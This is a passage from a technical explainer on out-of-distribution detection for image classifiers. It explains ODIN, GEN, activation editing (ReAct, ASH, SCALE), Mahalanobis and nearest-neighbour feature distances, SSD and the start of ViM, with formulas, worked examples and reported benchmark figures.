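ODIN uses a forward pass to compute the probabilities, a backward pass to find the gradient, and another forward pass for the changed image. For a small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum, and therefore the increase, tends to be larger for familiar images. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse. The label still comes from the original image, so the method doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

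In the original experiment, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. For a Wide ResNet on the same datasets, it reduced FPR95 only from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the remaining 20 as OOD. In that test, ODIN's FPR95 was 81.1%, only slightly better than the softmax score's 84.1%.

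These results depended on OOD data. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and chose the temperature and $\varepsilon$ that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. They report that the choice of tuning dataset seems unimportant, but a deployed system may have no OOD images to tune on. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original procedure yields a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset, and replaces that procedure with a search that uses only ID data.

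### GEN: generalised entropy

Entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability across the classes. In practice, ordinary (Shannon) entropy separates familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as the largest probability does. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, the two scores differed by about 0.2 AUROC points on both SVHN and CIFAR-100 for networks trained with the usual loss.

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, use a variant that reacts much more strongly to small probabilities. Let $p_{(1)}, p_{(2)}, \dots$ be the probabilities in decreasing order. The score is

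$$s_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\big(1 - p_{(m)}\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Training rewards the network for putting all the probability on one class, so Liu, Lochman and Zach expect its outputs for familiar images to come close to this. A small $\gamma$ magnifies slight departures from it. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.000001 still contributes 0.25.

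With a thousand classes, these small contributions can add up to far more than the few large ones, and random variation in them can change the ranking. GEN therefore uses only the $M$ largest probabilities. The dog and the unfamiliar object from the 1,000-class network show how much the choice of $M$ can matter.

| Score | Familiar dog | Unfamiliar object | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | no |
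| Maximum logit | 12 | 8 | yes |
| Energy | 13.4 | 8.3 | yes |
| GEN, $\gamma = 0.1$, $M = 100$ | −28.6 | −44.1 | yes |
| GEN, $\gamma = 0.1$, $M = 10$ | −5.0 | −4.8 | no |

For the dog, four breeds receive almost all the probability, so every other class gets only about 0.0000015, compared with 0.00025 for the object. GEN captures this difference with $M = 100$, but with $M = 10$ the dog's three extra breeds outweigh it.

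The original experiment applied GEN to six ImageNet classifiers and four OOD datasets, and its average AUROC was at least 3.5% better than that of any other post-hoc method tested. For a Swin transformer tested on textures, GEN had an AUROC of 89.4% and energy had 82.8%. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to mislead classifiers, GEN again had the higher AUROC (84.5% vs. 82.0%), but its FPR95 was worse (54% vs. 46%).

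GEN needs only the probabilities, so it also works for a commercial model whose owner keeps the features and training data secret, as long as the service returns enough of the probabilities without heavy rounding. However, GEN cannot distinguish the logits (10, 2, 1) from (5, −3, −4), because both produce the same probabilities.

### Editing the feature first

Instead of inventing another score, one can repair the feature before computing the logits. *ReAct* (2021) starts from the idea that unfamiliar images can produce a few abnormally large activations, the individual numbers in the feature. It replaces every activation above a limit $c$ with $c$:

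$$\bar{h}_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

The edited feature then passes through the final layer as usual, and any score on the outputs can follow.

Suppose a network has four activations and two classes, with weights (3, 3, −1, 2) for "cat" and (−1, −1, 3, 1) for "truck", and no offsets. A familiar cat produces the feature (1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2), and an unfamiliar image produces (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 4.0).

1. Without editing, the familiar cat has logits of 6.0 for "cat" and −1.4 for "truck", and an energy score of 6.0. The unfamiliar image has logits of 9.3 and 4.1, and an energy score of 9.3. It ranks higher because of its last activation, which alone adds 8 to the cat logit.
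2. With a limit of 1.0, the cat's feature stays the same, but the unfamiliar feature becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 1.0).
3. The unfamiliar image now has logits of 3.3 and 1.1, and an energy score of 3.4. The cat still has 6.0, so the order is correct.

ReAct clips activations at a limit set by a percentile of the activations of in-distribution (ID) images. At the 90th percentile, clipping also changes a tenth of the ID activations. The original 2021 evaluation compared ReAct with other post-hoc detectors.

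ASH, short for activation shaping, treats large activations in nearly the opposite way. It keeps only the largest activations, sets the rest (most of them) to zero, and adjusts the ones it kept. One common rule multiplies the kept activations by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of those kept. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested ASH with the energy score on three ID and ten OOD datasets, and reported better detection than all methods of the time. Editing the feature can change the predicted label, so the paper also considers the trade-off with classification accuracy. A system can avoid this trade-off by taking the label from the unedited feature, which only requires computing the final layer twice.

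SCALE, which Xu, Chen, Franchi and Yao introduced in 2023, drops the pruning and rescales the whole feature. Its 2025 successor, AdaSCALE, adapts the scaling to each image. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) group AdaSCALE with ODIN as methods that use gradients to modify the input, and note that these methods need additional forward and backward passes. SCALE does not need these additional passes.

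### Why an edit can help one network and harm another

Rescaling the feature multiplies the logits by about the same factor, so it improves separation only if familiar images tend to receive the larger factor. In the example with four activations, keeping the two largest and applying the $e^r$ rule gives a factor of 3.18 for the cat and 2.98 for the unfamiliar image. The cat's factor is larger, but not by enough to correct the order of the energy scores, which clipping had done. The scores become 18.1 for the cat and 26.6 for the unfamiliar image, a wider gap than before rescaling.

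A network that identifies each class by a few very strong activations could reverse this result. ReAct would clip those activations and lower the scores of images from familiar classes. ASH would keep the same activations and enlarge them.

These methods also depend on the layers before the feature. In a ResNet, the feature comes from ReLU units, so no activation is negative and $r$ is always at least 1. Many vision transformers instead end with a normalisation step that produces both positive and negative values. The feature (1.0, −0.8, 0.1, −0.2) has a sum of 0.1, and its two largest activations sum to 1.1, so $r$ is 0.09 and the factor is 1.10. Changing −0.8 to −1.2 lowers $r$ to −0.27 and the factor to 0.76. An activation that the method then discards can therefore determine whether the remaining ones grow or shrink. ReAct is also less useful with such features, because it sets no lower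 limit and so leaves extreme negative values unchanged.

This may explain the uneven record of feature editing, including the failure of ASH on some networks. Other methods also have uneven records. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested eleven detection methods on many ImageNet networks and found that many of the methods did not consistently improve on the maximum softmax probability.

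### Which settings need tuning?

| Method | Settings | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit | none | none needed |
| Energy | temperature | fixed at 1 |
| ODIN | temperature and $\varepsilon$ | originally, images from each OOD test dataset |
| GEN | $\gamma$ and $M$ | a recommended value or validation images |
| ReAct | percentile for the limit $c$ | ID activations for $c$, validation images for the percentile |
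| ASH, SCALE, AdaSCALE | strength of the pruning or scaling | validation images |

DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a tutorial for a detection software library, lists 0.1 as the value of $\gamma$ proposed in the original GEN paper. Gupta and colleagues classify ASH and SCALE as methods that work only at inference time, and ReAct as partly a calibration method because it needs ID activations to set its limit. With either kind of method, someone must still choose how strongly to apply it.

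Pasarkar and Dieng chose such settings without real OOD images, using a validation set that mixed ID images from the training data with images of random noise. This is practical for a developer who has only ID data, but noise looks nothing like a photograph of an unknown animal, so a setting that rejects noise well may detect few near-OOD images.

Even choosing between simple scores can rely on OOD images. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) chose between the maximum softmax probability and entropy by comparing their AUROC on ID and OOD validation images kept separate from the test images. An operator without OOD images cannot make that comparison.

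## How does distance to the training features reveal an unfamiliar image?

A developer who still has the training images can compute their features and measure how far a new image's features are from them. The classifier's outputs can miss this kind of unfamiliarity, because a network can be very confident about images far from its training data.

Mahalanobis distance summarises the training features by one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix. K-nearest-neighbour distance uses the individual features, without assuming a shape for their distribution.

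### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature of each class and one covariance matrix for the deviations from these means:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature of training image $i$, $y_i$ is its class, $n_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, and $n$ is the total. The squared distance to a class and the score are

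$$d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c), \qquad s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c d_c(h).$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. Suppose the features have two dimensions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the nearest class has its mean at (5, 5). The points (7, 5) and (5, 7) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but (7, 5) is one standard deviation away and scores −1, while (5, 7) is four standard deviations away and scores −16.

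All classes share one covariance matrix because a separate matrix for each would need too much data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which is too few to estimate an invertible 512 × 512 matrix. Pooling all 50,000 images provides enough data but assumes that every class has the same spread.

The score also assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The log density of class $c$ is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c(h)$ plus a constant shared by all classes, so the score ranks images by their density under the closest class.

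Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that normal distributions with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But the converse doesn't hold. If we multiply the density of every class by the same function of the feature, the class probabilities keep the softmax form, because the common factor cancels. We therefore can't learn this factor by training a softmax classifier, even though the factor determines how common a feature is overall.

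Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. This supports using the means and covariance to separate known classes, but it is weak evidence about density far from those classes.

The original method also changes the pixels slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does, and combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers using weights fitted on validation images. Lee and colleagues reported the following results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the house numbers in SVHN.

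| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 68% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer only | 45% | 93.9% |
| with changed pixels | 8% | 98.3% |
| with several layers | 9% | 98.4% |
| with both | 4% | 99.1% |

The distance alone was clearly worse than ODIN, so the method's lead came from the additions. With both additions, the FPR was below 5% at a TPR of 95%, which means the method could reach a TPR of at least 95% on this pair of datasets with the FPR limited to 5%. Most later work uses only the last hidden layer.

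### Subtracting a background distance

Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, investigated why, using a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. They split the distance into contributions from perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$:

$$d_c(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

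where $a_j$ is the deviation from the class mean along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training features along it. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images were clearly farther away than ID images. In the rest, the two groups had similar distances.

These remaining directions add noise. If the features are normal, each direction contributes 1 on average for an ID image, with a variance of 2. Suppose OOD images average 0.2 more in each of the 120 useful directions, with the same variance. The gap between the ID and OOD averages is then 24. With only those directions, the standard deviation is about 15 and the AUROC about 0.86. With all 640 directions of this network, the gap is still 24, but the standard deviation rises to about 36 and the AUROC falls to about 0.68.

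The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single background distribution. To obtain it, Ren and colleagues fit one mean and one covariance matrix to all training features without using their labels. If $d_0(h)$ is the squared distance to this distribution, the score is

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = d_0(h) - \min_c d_c(h).$$

In directions where the class means hardly differ, the features spread about as much around their class means as around the overall mean. These directions therefore add almost equal amounts to the two distances, and the amounts cancel when one distance is subtracted from the other. On the CIFAR-100 network, this subtraction raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%.

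Apart from constants, the relative score is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the closest class's density to the background density. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score has the same form, but with the true OOD density in place of the background density. The relative score should therefore work best when OOD features are spread broadly over the region the training features occupy, as near-OOD features may be.

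| Network | ID | OOD | Mahalanobis | Relative | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

These AUROC figures from Ren and colleagues show only a small lead over the softmax score on the Wide ResNet. The vision transformer was pretrained on a much larger dataset. Subtracting the background improved its detection by almost 13 points before it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, but made detection slightly worse afterward. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most feature directions useful, leaving less noise to cancel.

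The plain distance does not always detect unfamiliar inputs better when the network classifies better. When Ren and colleagues trained a network on DNA sequences, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 66% to 53%. The AUROC of the relative score rose with accuracy, to 69%.

### Features of unequal length

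The plain distance also varies widely between ImageNet networks of similar accuracy. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace this to the length of the feature vector, $\lVert h \rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

In many dimensions, normally distributed feature vectors should all have nearly the same length. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent normal values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average length of about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The feature vectors of SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 feature values, varied much more in length, both within and between classes. The classes also differed in spread, so one covariance matrix could not fit them all.

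As a result, longer features tended to have larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the images were familiar. OOD images with short features therefore looked familiar. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them. Images of a single colour, such as plain black, often produce short features, which helps explain why the score can miss these apparently easy cases.

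The remedy is to divide every feature by its length,

$$z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets. The average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and for SwinV2-B it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. On a set of 17 simple synthetic image types, SwinV2-B had previously had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten of them. With normalised features, it had none.

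Normalisation made the plain distance worse for three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers whose features already had fairly similar lengths, and the third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalisation helped the relative score less, lowering its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9% and raising it from 62.5% to 70.4% on the same ResNet-50. Subtracting a background is therefore not a safe default once the features are normalised.

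### The k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do not assume that features follow a normal distribution. They tested the features of each class for normality and rejected it at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject normality because of harmless deviations, so the result does not show how much the assumption harms detection.

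The method has four steps.

1. Compute the feature of every training image, scale it to unit length and store it.
2. Scale the feature of the new image to unit length too, which gives $z$.
3. Compute the ordinary Euclidean distance from $z$ to each stored feature and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest distance and change its sign.

If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored feature, the score is

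$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -r_k(z), \qquad r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

The threshold comes from ID images as usual, and the search doesn't use class labels. The distance between two unit-length features at an angle $\theta$ is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which increases with the angle, so ranking neighbours by distance is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity.

Features with two values lie on a circle after scaling. Suppose one class has training features at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees, another at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 degrees, and $k = 3$.

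A new image at 8 degrees has its three nearest neighbours at 10, 5 and 15 degrees. The third is 7 degrees away, so the distance is $2\sin(3.5°)$, or about 0.12, and the score is −0.12. A new image at 50 degrees, between the classes, has its two nearest neighbours at 20 and 15 degrees. The features at 10 and 90 degrees tie for third, both 40 degrees away. The distance is $2\sin(20°)$, or about 0.68, so the score is −0.68. A threshold of −0.3 accepts the first image and rejects the second.

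Using the third neighbour instead of the first protects against stray training features. If one odd training image had a feature at 52 degrees, the distance from the unfamiliar image at 50 degrees to its nearest neighbour would fall from 0.52 to 0.03, and the image would look more familiar than almost anything else. The distance to its third neighbour would fall only from 0.68 to 0.60.

### How large should k be?

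A large $k$ can also cause errors. The table shows the distances of the two new images, without the stray feature.

| $k$ | Distance at 8 degrees | Distance at 50 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 0.77 |

Each class has only five training features, so with $k = 6$ the familiar image's sixth-nearest neighbour comes from the other class, 82 degrees away. The familiar image then wrongly ranks below the unfamiliar one.

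Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and chose one for each training dataset using a validation procedure from earlier work. They used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value is close to the number of training images per class, so the nearest neighbours of some familiar images may include images from other classes. This does less harm than in the example if the classes are similar, such as two breeds of dog.

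The best $k$ depends on how many features the developer stores. It was 1,000 with the full ImageNet training set and 10 with a random 1% of it. Both values are the same share of the stored features, so the distance measures how far one must go from the new image to reach that share of the training distribution. The smaller sample only makes the measurement noisier. Averaging the distances to the first $k$ neighbours gave similar results to using only the distance to the $k$-th.

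In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) applied the method to radar images with $k$ set to 1, 10 and 100. They set the threshold to reject about 1% of reference images and considered the differences in results between the three values insignificant. For familiar images, the rejection rate stayed between 1.0% and 1.7%. But for radar images taken from a steeper angle, one network rejected 82% with $k = 1$ and 65% with $k = 100$. That set had only 114 images, but the other three networks also rejected fewer of them at $k = 100$.

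### Memory and search time

Storing a ResNet-50 feature for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes in single precision. Storing a random 1% of these features takes about 105 megabytes. The class means and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance take about 25 megabytes, and their size does not grow with the number of training images.

An exact search of the full ImageNet set needs about 2.6 billion multiplications per new image. Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per image for the softmax score and 10.3 for the nearest-neighbour score, both including the time to run the network. When they searched only 1% of the features, the extra time was too small to measure, and the average FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. For a network with contrastive training, described below, it rose from 38.5% to 39.2%.

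In the same comparison, Mahalanobis distance took 35.8 milliseconds. Pasarkar and Dieng measured an even larger gap on a ResNet-50, where the normalised relative score took 64.7 milliseconds and GEN took 0.6. They say the computation for such scores is proportional to $CN^2$, or about 4.2 billion multiplications for $C$ = 1,000 classes and $N$ = 2,048 feature values.

We can avoid that extra computation when all classes share one covariance matrix. We multiply the feature once by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and then compute Euclidean distances to class means that were transformed the same way in advance. This takes $N^2 + CN$ multiplications, or about 6.2 million. The published timings therefore depend more on the particular implementations than on the method.

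### What does normalisation discard?

Scaling a feature to unit length keeps its direction and discards its length. The features (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). If ID and OOD images differ only in the length of their features, no threshold on a score computed from normalised features can separate them. The energy score might separate them, because longer features usually produce larger logits.

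Sun and colleagues nevertheless found normalisation essential. On their contrastively trained ImageNet network, it lowered the average FPR95 by 61 percentage points. ID features were longer than OOD features, so length could help separate the two. But longer features tend to have larger raw distances, which made ID images look more like OOD ones.

For example, two familiar features of length 10 at an angle of 70 degrees are 11.5 apart. An unfamiliar feature of length 1, at a right angle to its nearest neighbour of length 10, is 10.0 away from it, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar by raw distance. After normalisation, the distances are 1.15 and 1.41, and the unfamiliar image is correctly farther from its neighbour.

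Müller and Hein found that OOD features are not always shorter across networks, so using feature length as a separate score, with short features treated as unfamiliar, may fail when the network changes.

### Distance as an estimate of density

A short distance to the $k$-th neighbour means that many training features are nearby, so it can serve as an estimate of the ID density. After normalisation, features with $N$ values lie on a sphere whose surface has $N - 1$ dimensions. The part of the surface within a small distance $r$ of a point has an area of about $c\,r^{N-1}$, where $c$ is a constant. If this region contains $k$ of the $n$ stored features, the estimated density is

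$$\hat{p}_{\text{ID}}(z) = \frac{k/n}{c\, r_k(z)^{N-1}}.$$

On the circle, a point's three nearest neighbours make up 30% of the training features. Around the point at 8 degrees, they lie within an arc of 14 degrees, so the density is about 2.1% per degree. Around the point at 50 degrees, the arc is 80 degrees long and the density is only about 0.4% per degree.

With 512 feature values, the exponent is 511, so a distance 1% longer gives a density estimate about 160 times lower. These estimates mean little in themselves, but detection only requires ranking the images, and a shorter distance always gives a higher estimate.

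Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on the distance can be equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that an image is ID. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of incoming images is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image with feature $z$ is ID is

$$P(\text{ID} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{ID}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{ID}}(z) + \varepsilon\, p_{\text{OOD}}(z)}.$$

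The theorem assumes that the OOD density has the same value $c_0$ wherever the ID density is below a certain level, and is zero everywhere else. Under this assumption, accepting images whose estimated probability is at least $\beta$ is the same as accepting those with

$$r_k(z)^{N-1} \leq \frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_0}\cdot\frac{k}{c\,n}.$$

The proof sets the level at the density where the rule switches from rejecting to accepting, so that the two rules agree. The distance threshold follows from the assumption about OOD images, but the proof does not show that real OOD images satisfy that assumption.

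The theorem also doesn't guarantee an accurate density estimate with realistic amounts of data. The paper's bound on the estimation error contains the term $(k/n)^{1/(N-1)}$, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows relative to $k$. With the CIFAR-10 settings ($k = 50$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $N = 512$), this term is still about 0.99. If the features lie close to a surface with only ten dimensions, it would be about 0.5. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

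Near-OOD images can easily violate the assumption, because their features may fall where ID features are dense. An unfamiliar animal at 12 degrees on the circle would have a distance of 0.12, and a familiar image at 0 degrees would have a distance of 0.17. The unfamiliar animal would rank as more familiar, and an adaptive threshold could not change that order.

Distance also works less well for classes with widely spread features. Suppose a third class has training features at 200, 220, 240, 260 and 280 degrees. A familiar image at 230 degrees has a distance of 0.52, while an unfamiliar one at 35 degrees, just outside the first class, has a distance of 0.43. A shared covariance matrix causes the same problem for Mahalanobis distance.

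The local outlier factor, introduced in 2000, corrects for uneven density by comparing the distances around a point with those around its neighbours. But when Sun and colleagues tested it on a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, its average FPR95 was 40%, compared with 11% for the plain nearest-neighbour distance.

An unusual feature also doesn't mean that the network will misclassify the image. Rainey and colleagues trained their networks on simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. With $k = 1$, the detector rejected between 48% and 92% of simulated images without the noise, depending on the network, although the networks still classified these images accurately.

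### Contrastive training and SSD

Distances are more informative if training has already placed the features of similar images close together. In contrastive training, each image is altered in two ways, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and the network learns to give the two copies features that are close to each other and far from those of other images.

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) combines this training with Mahalanobis distance and needs no class labels. It scales the features to unit length, divides them into clusters, and computes the distance to the nearest cluster using that cluster's mean and covariance. A variant, SSD+, uses labels in training and treats all images of a class as copies of one another. Even with labels, Sehwag and colleagues found that clusters worked better than classes for computing the distance.

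Their explanation for the success of Mahalanobis distance seems to conflict with the analysis by Ren and colleagues. On a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, the directions with the largest variance were the least useful for detection, so scaling them down helped, but these were the useful directions on Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network. The training methods and datasets both differed, so a rule about which directions to keep may not carry over from one network to another.

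Sehwag and colleagues also considered a developer who has one to five images from each OOD class. They altered these images to create more, estimated an OOD mean and covariance, and subtracted the distance to the OOD images from the distance to the ID images. The relative Mahalanobis score also subtracts one distance from another, but it computes the subtracted distance from the training images instead of OOD images.

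SSD and SSD+ require a particular kind of training, so they are not purely post-hoc. Neither is the nearest-neighbour distance when developers improve it by training the network contrastively.

### The experiments of 2022

Sun and colleagues compared the scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged the CIFAR-10 figures over five OOD datasets and the ImageNet figures over four.

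| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | Maximum softmax probability | 57.7% | 90.9% | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| standard | Energy | 38.0% | 93.1% | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| standard | Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 86.5% | 87.4% | 55.5% |
| standard | Nearest neighbour | 29.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% | 84.4% |
| contrastive | SSD+ | 16.5% | 97.2% | 63.2% | 80.1% |
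| contrastive | Nearest neighbour | 11.1% | 97.9% | 38.5% | 90.9% |

With standard training on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour distance had a lower average FPR95 than energy only because of one dataset, photographs of textures, where its FPR95 was 11% and energy's was 54%. On the other three datasets, which show plants and scenes, it averaged 69% and energy averaged 60%. Its average AUROC was also worse than energy's. A developer who expects unfamiliar objects and places would have little reason to prefer it on this network.

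Contrastive training improved the results considerably, but the loss function may not explain all of the gain, because on CIFAR-10 the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and the standard one for 100. On ImageNet textures, contrastive training made detection worse, raising the nearest-neighbour FPR95 from 11% to 16%. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that many supposedly OOD images in two of the four test sets contained ImageNet objects, which makes the ImageNet figures harder to interpret.

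On a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour distance had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis distance on all four datasets, including 7% versus 18% on plants and 40% versus 71% on textures. Sun and colleagues also combined their distance with ReAct, which clips large activations. On the contrastive ImageNet network, this lowered the average FPR95 from 38.5% to 26.5%. Features from the last hidden layer worked better than those from the smaller layer to which contrastive training applies its loss, probably because the smaller layer discards more information.

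On the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour FPR95 was 2.4% for SVHN, so the TPR achievable under a 5% limit on the false positive rate was at least 95%. The FPR95 was 23% for scenes from Places365 and 39% for CIFAR-100, so the TPR achievable under the same limit was below 95% for both.

Sun and colleagues say their score outperforms Mahalanobis distance because it does not assume that the features are normally distributed. This explanation is uncertain for the networks with standard training, because Sun and colleagues normalised the features for their own score, while the Mahalanobis score of 2018 uses raw features. When Müller and Hein normalised the features for both scores, Mahalanobis distance had the lower average FPR95 on all 44 ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was lower on seven of eight networks and almost the same on the other.

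SSD+ is a fairer comparison because it also normalises, and the nearest-neighbour distance beat it by 25 percentage points on ImageNet. But Müller and Hein also tested a contrastively trained ResNet-50, on different OOD datasets, and found the opposite order. Normalised Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 44.5%, compared with 47.0% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 95.5% for Mahalanobis distance on raw features. On that network, normalisation mattered far more than the choice of distance.

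## How does virtual-logit matching combine features and logits?

Scores computed from the outputs and scores computed from the feature often miss different images. Wang and colleagues observed this when they tested BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, on photographs of textures and on plants from the wildlife photo collection iNaturalist. The table compares the AUROC of two scores. The residual measures how far a feature extends outside the directions that training features usually occupy. KL matching compares an image's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each class.

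| Score | Computed from | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | feature | 97.7% | 76.8% |
| KL matching | probabilities | 86.9% | 93.0% |

Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines the residual with the energy score. It turns the residual into a logit for an extra, "virtual" class of unfamiliar images, and appends it to the classifier's own logits.

### Changes that leave the logits the same

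A feature can change without affecting the logits only in directions perpendicular to all the class weight vectors, each a column of $W$. These directions make up the null space of $W^\top$.

Suppose a network has three feature values and two classes, with weights (1, 0, 1) for "cat" and (0, 1, 1) for "truck", and no offsets. The feature vector (3, 1, 2) gives logits of 5 and 3. Adding (2, 2, −2) changes the feature vector to (5, 3, 0), but the logits are still 5 and 3.

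Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, used the null space to detect such changes. Their score, NuSA, is the share of the feature's length that remains after removing its null-space part:

$$s_{\text{NuSA}}(x) = \frac{\lVert h_W \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h_W$ is the projection of the feature onto the space spanned by the weight vectors. In the example, NuSA is 0.95 for the first feature and 0.61 for the second.

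Cook and colleagues originally used NuSA in the training loss as well as for scoring, so it was not purely post-hoc. They trained small networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other five as unknown, repeating this for all 252 possible splits. NuSA did better than several standard outlier detectors but worse than nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor. The small networks took their inputs from a Wide ResNet trained on all ten classes, so the features had already been trained on the "unknown" classes.

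Wang and colleagues computed NuSA on BiT without retraining it and obtained an AUROC of 95.5% on textures, higher than that of any score they computed from the logits or probabilities. But NuSA is only useful if the null space contains more than the zero vector. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768 feature values and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its weight vectors normally span the whole feature space and every image has a NuSA of 1.

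### The principal space and the residual

ViM chooses its directions from the training features instead of the weights. It first moves the origin of the feature space so that the offsets $b$ disappear from the formula for the logits:

$$o = -(W^\top)^{+}b, \qquad h' = h - o, \qquad \ell = W^\top h'.$$

The symbol $^+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that have no inverse. If the network in the example has offsets of 1 and −1, the feature (3, 1, 2) gives logits of 6 and 2. The new origin is (−1, 1, 0), so the shifted feature is (4, 0, 2), which gives the same logits without adding the offsets.

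When a model has fewer feature values than classes, as ViT-B/16 does, usually no origin removes the offsets exactly, so the formula gives the closest fit. This affects only the point from which ViM measures the residual, because ViM still takes the logits directly from the classifier.

The next step is to put the shifted training features into the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the sum of the squared training features along that direction. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal space. The remaining $N - D$ eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix $R$, and the length of the residual is

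$$r(x) = \lVert R^\top h' \rVert.$$

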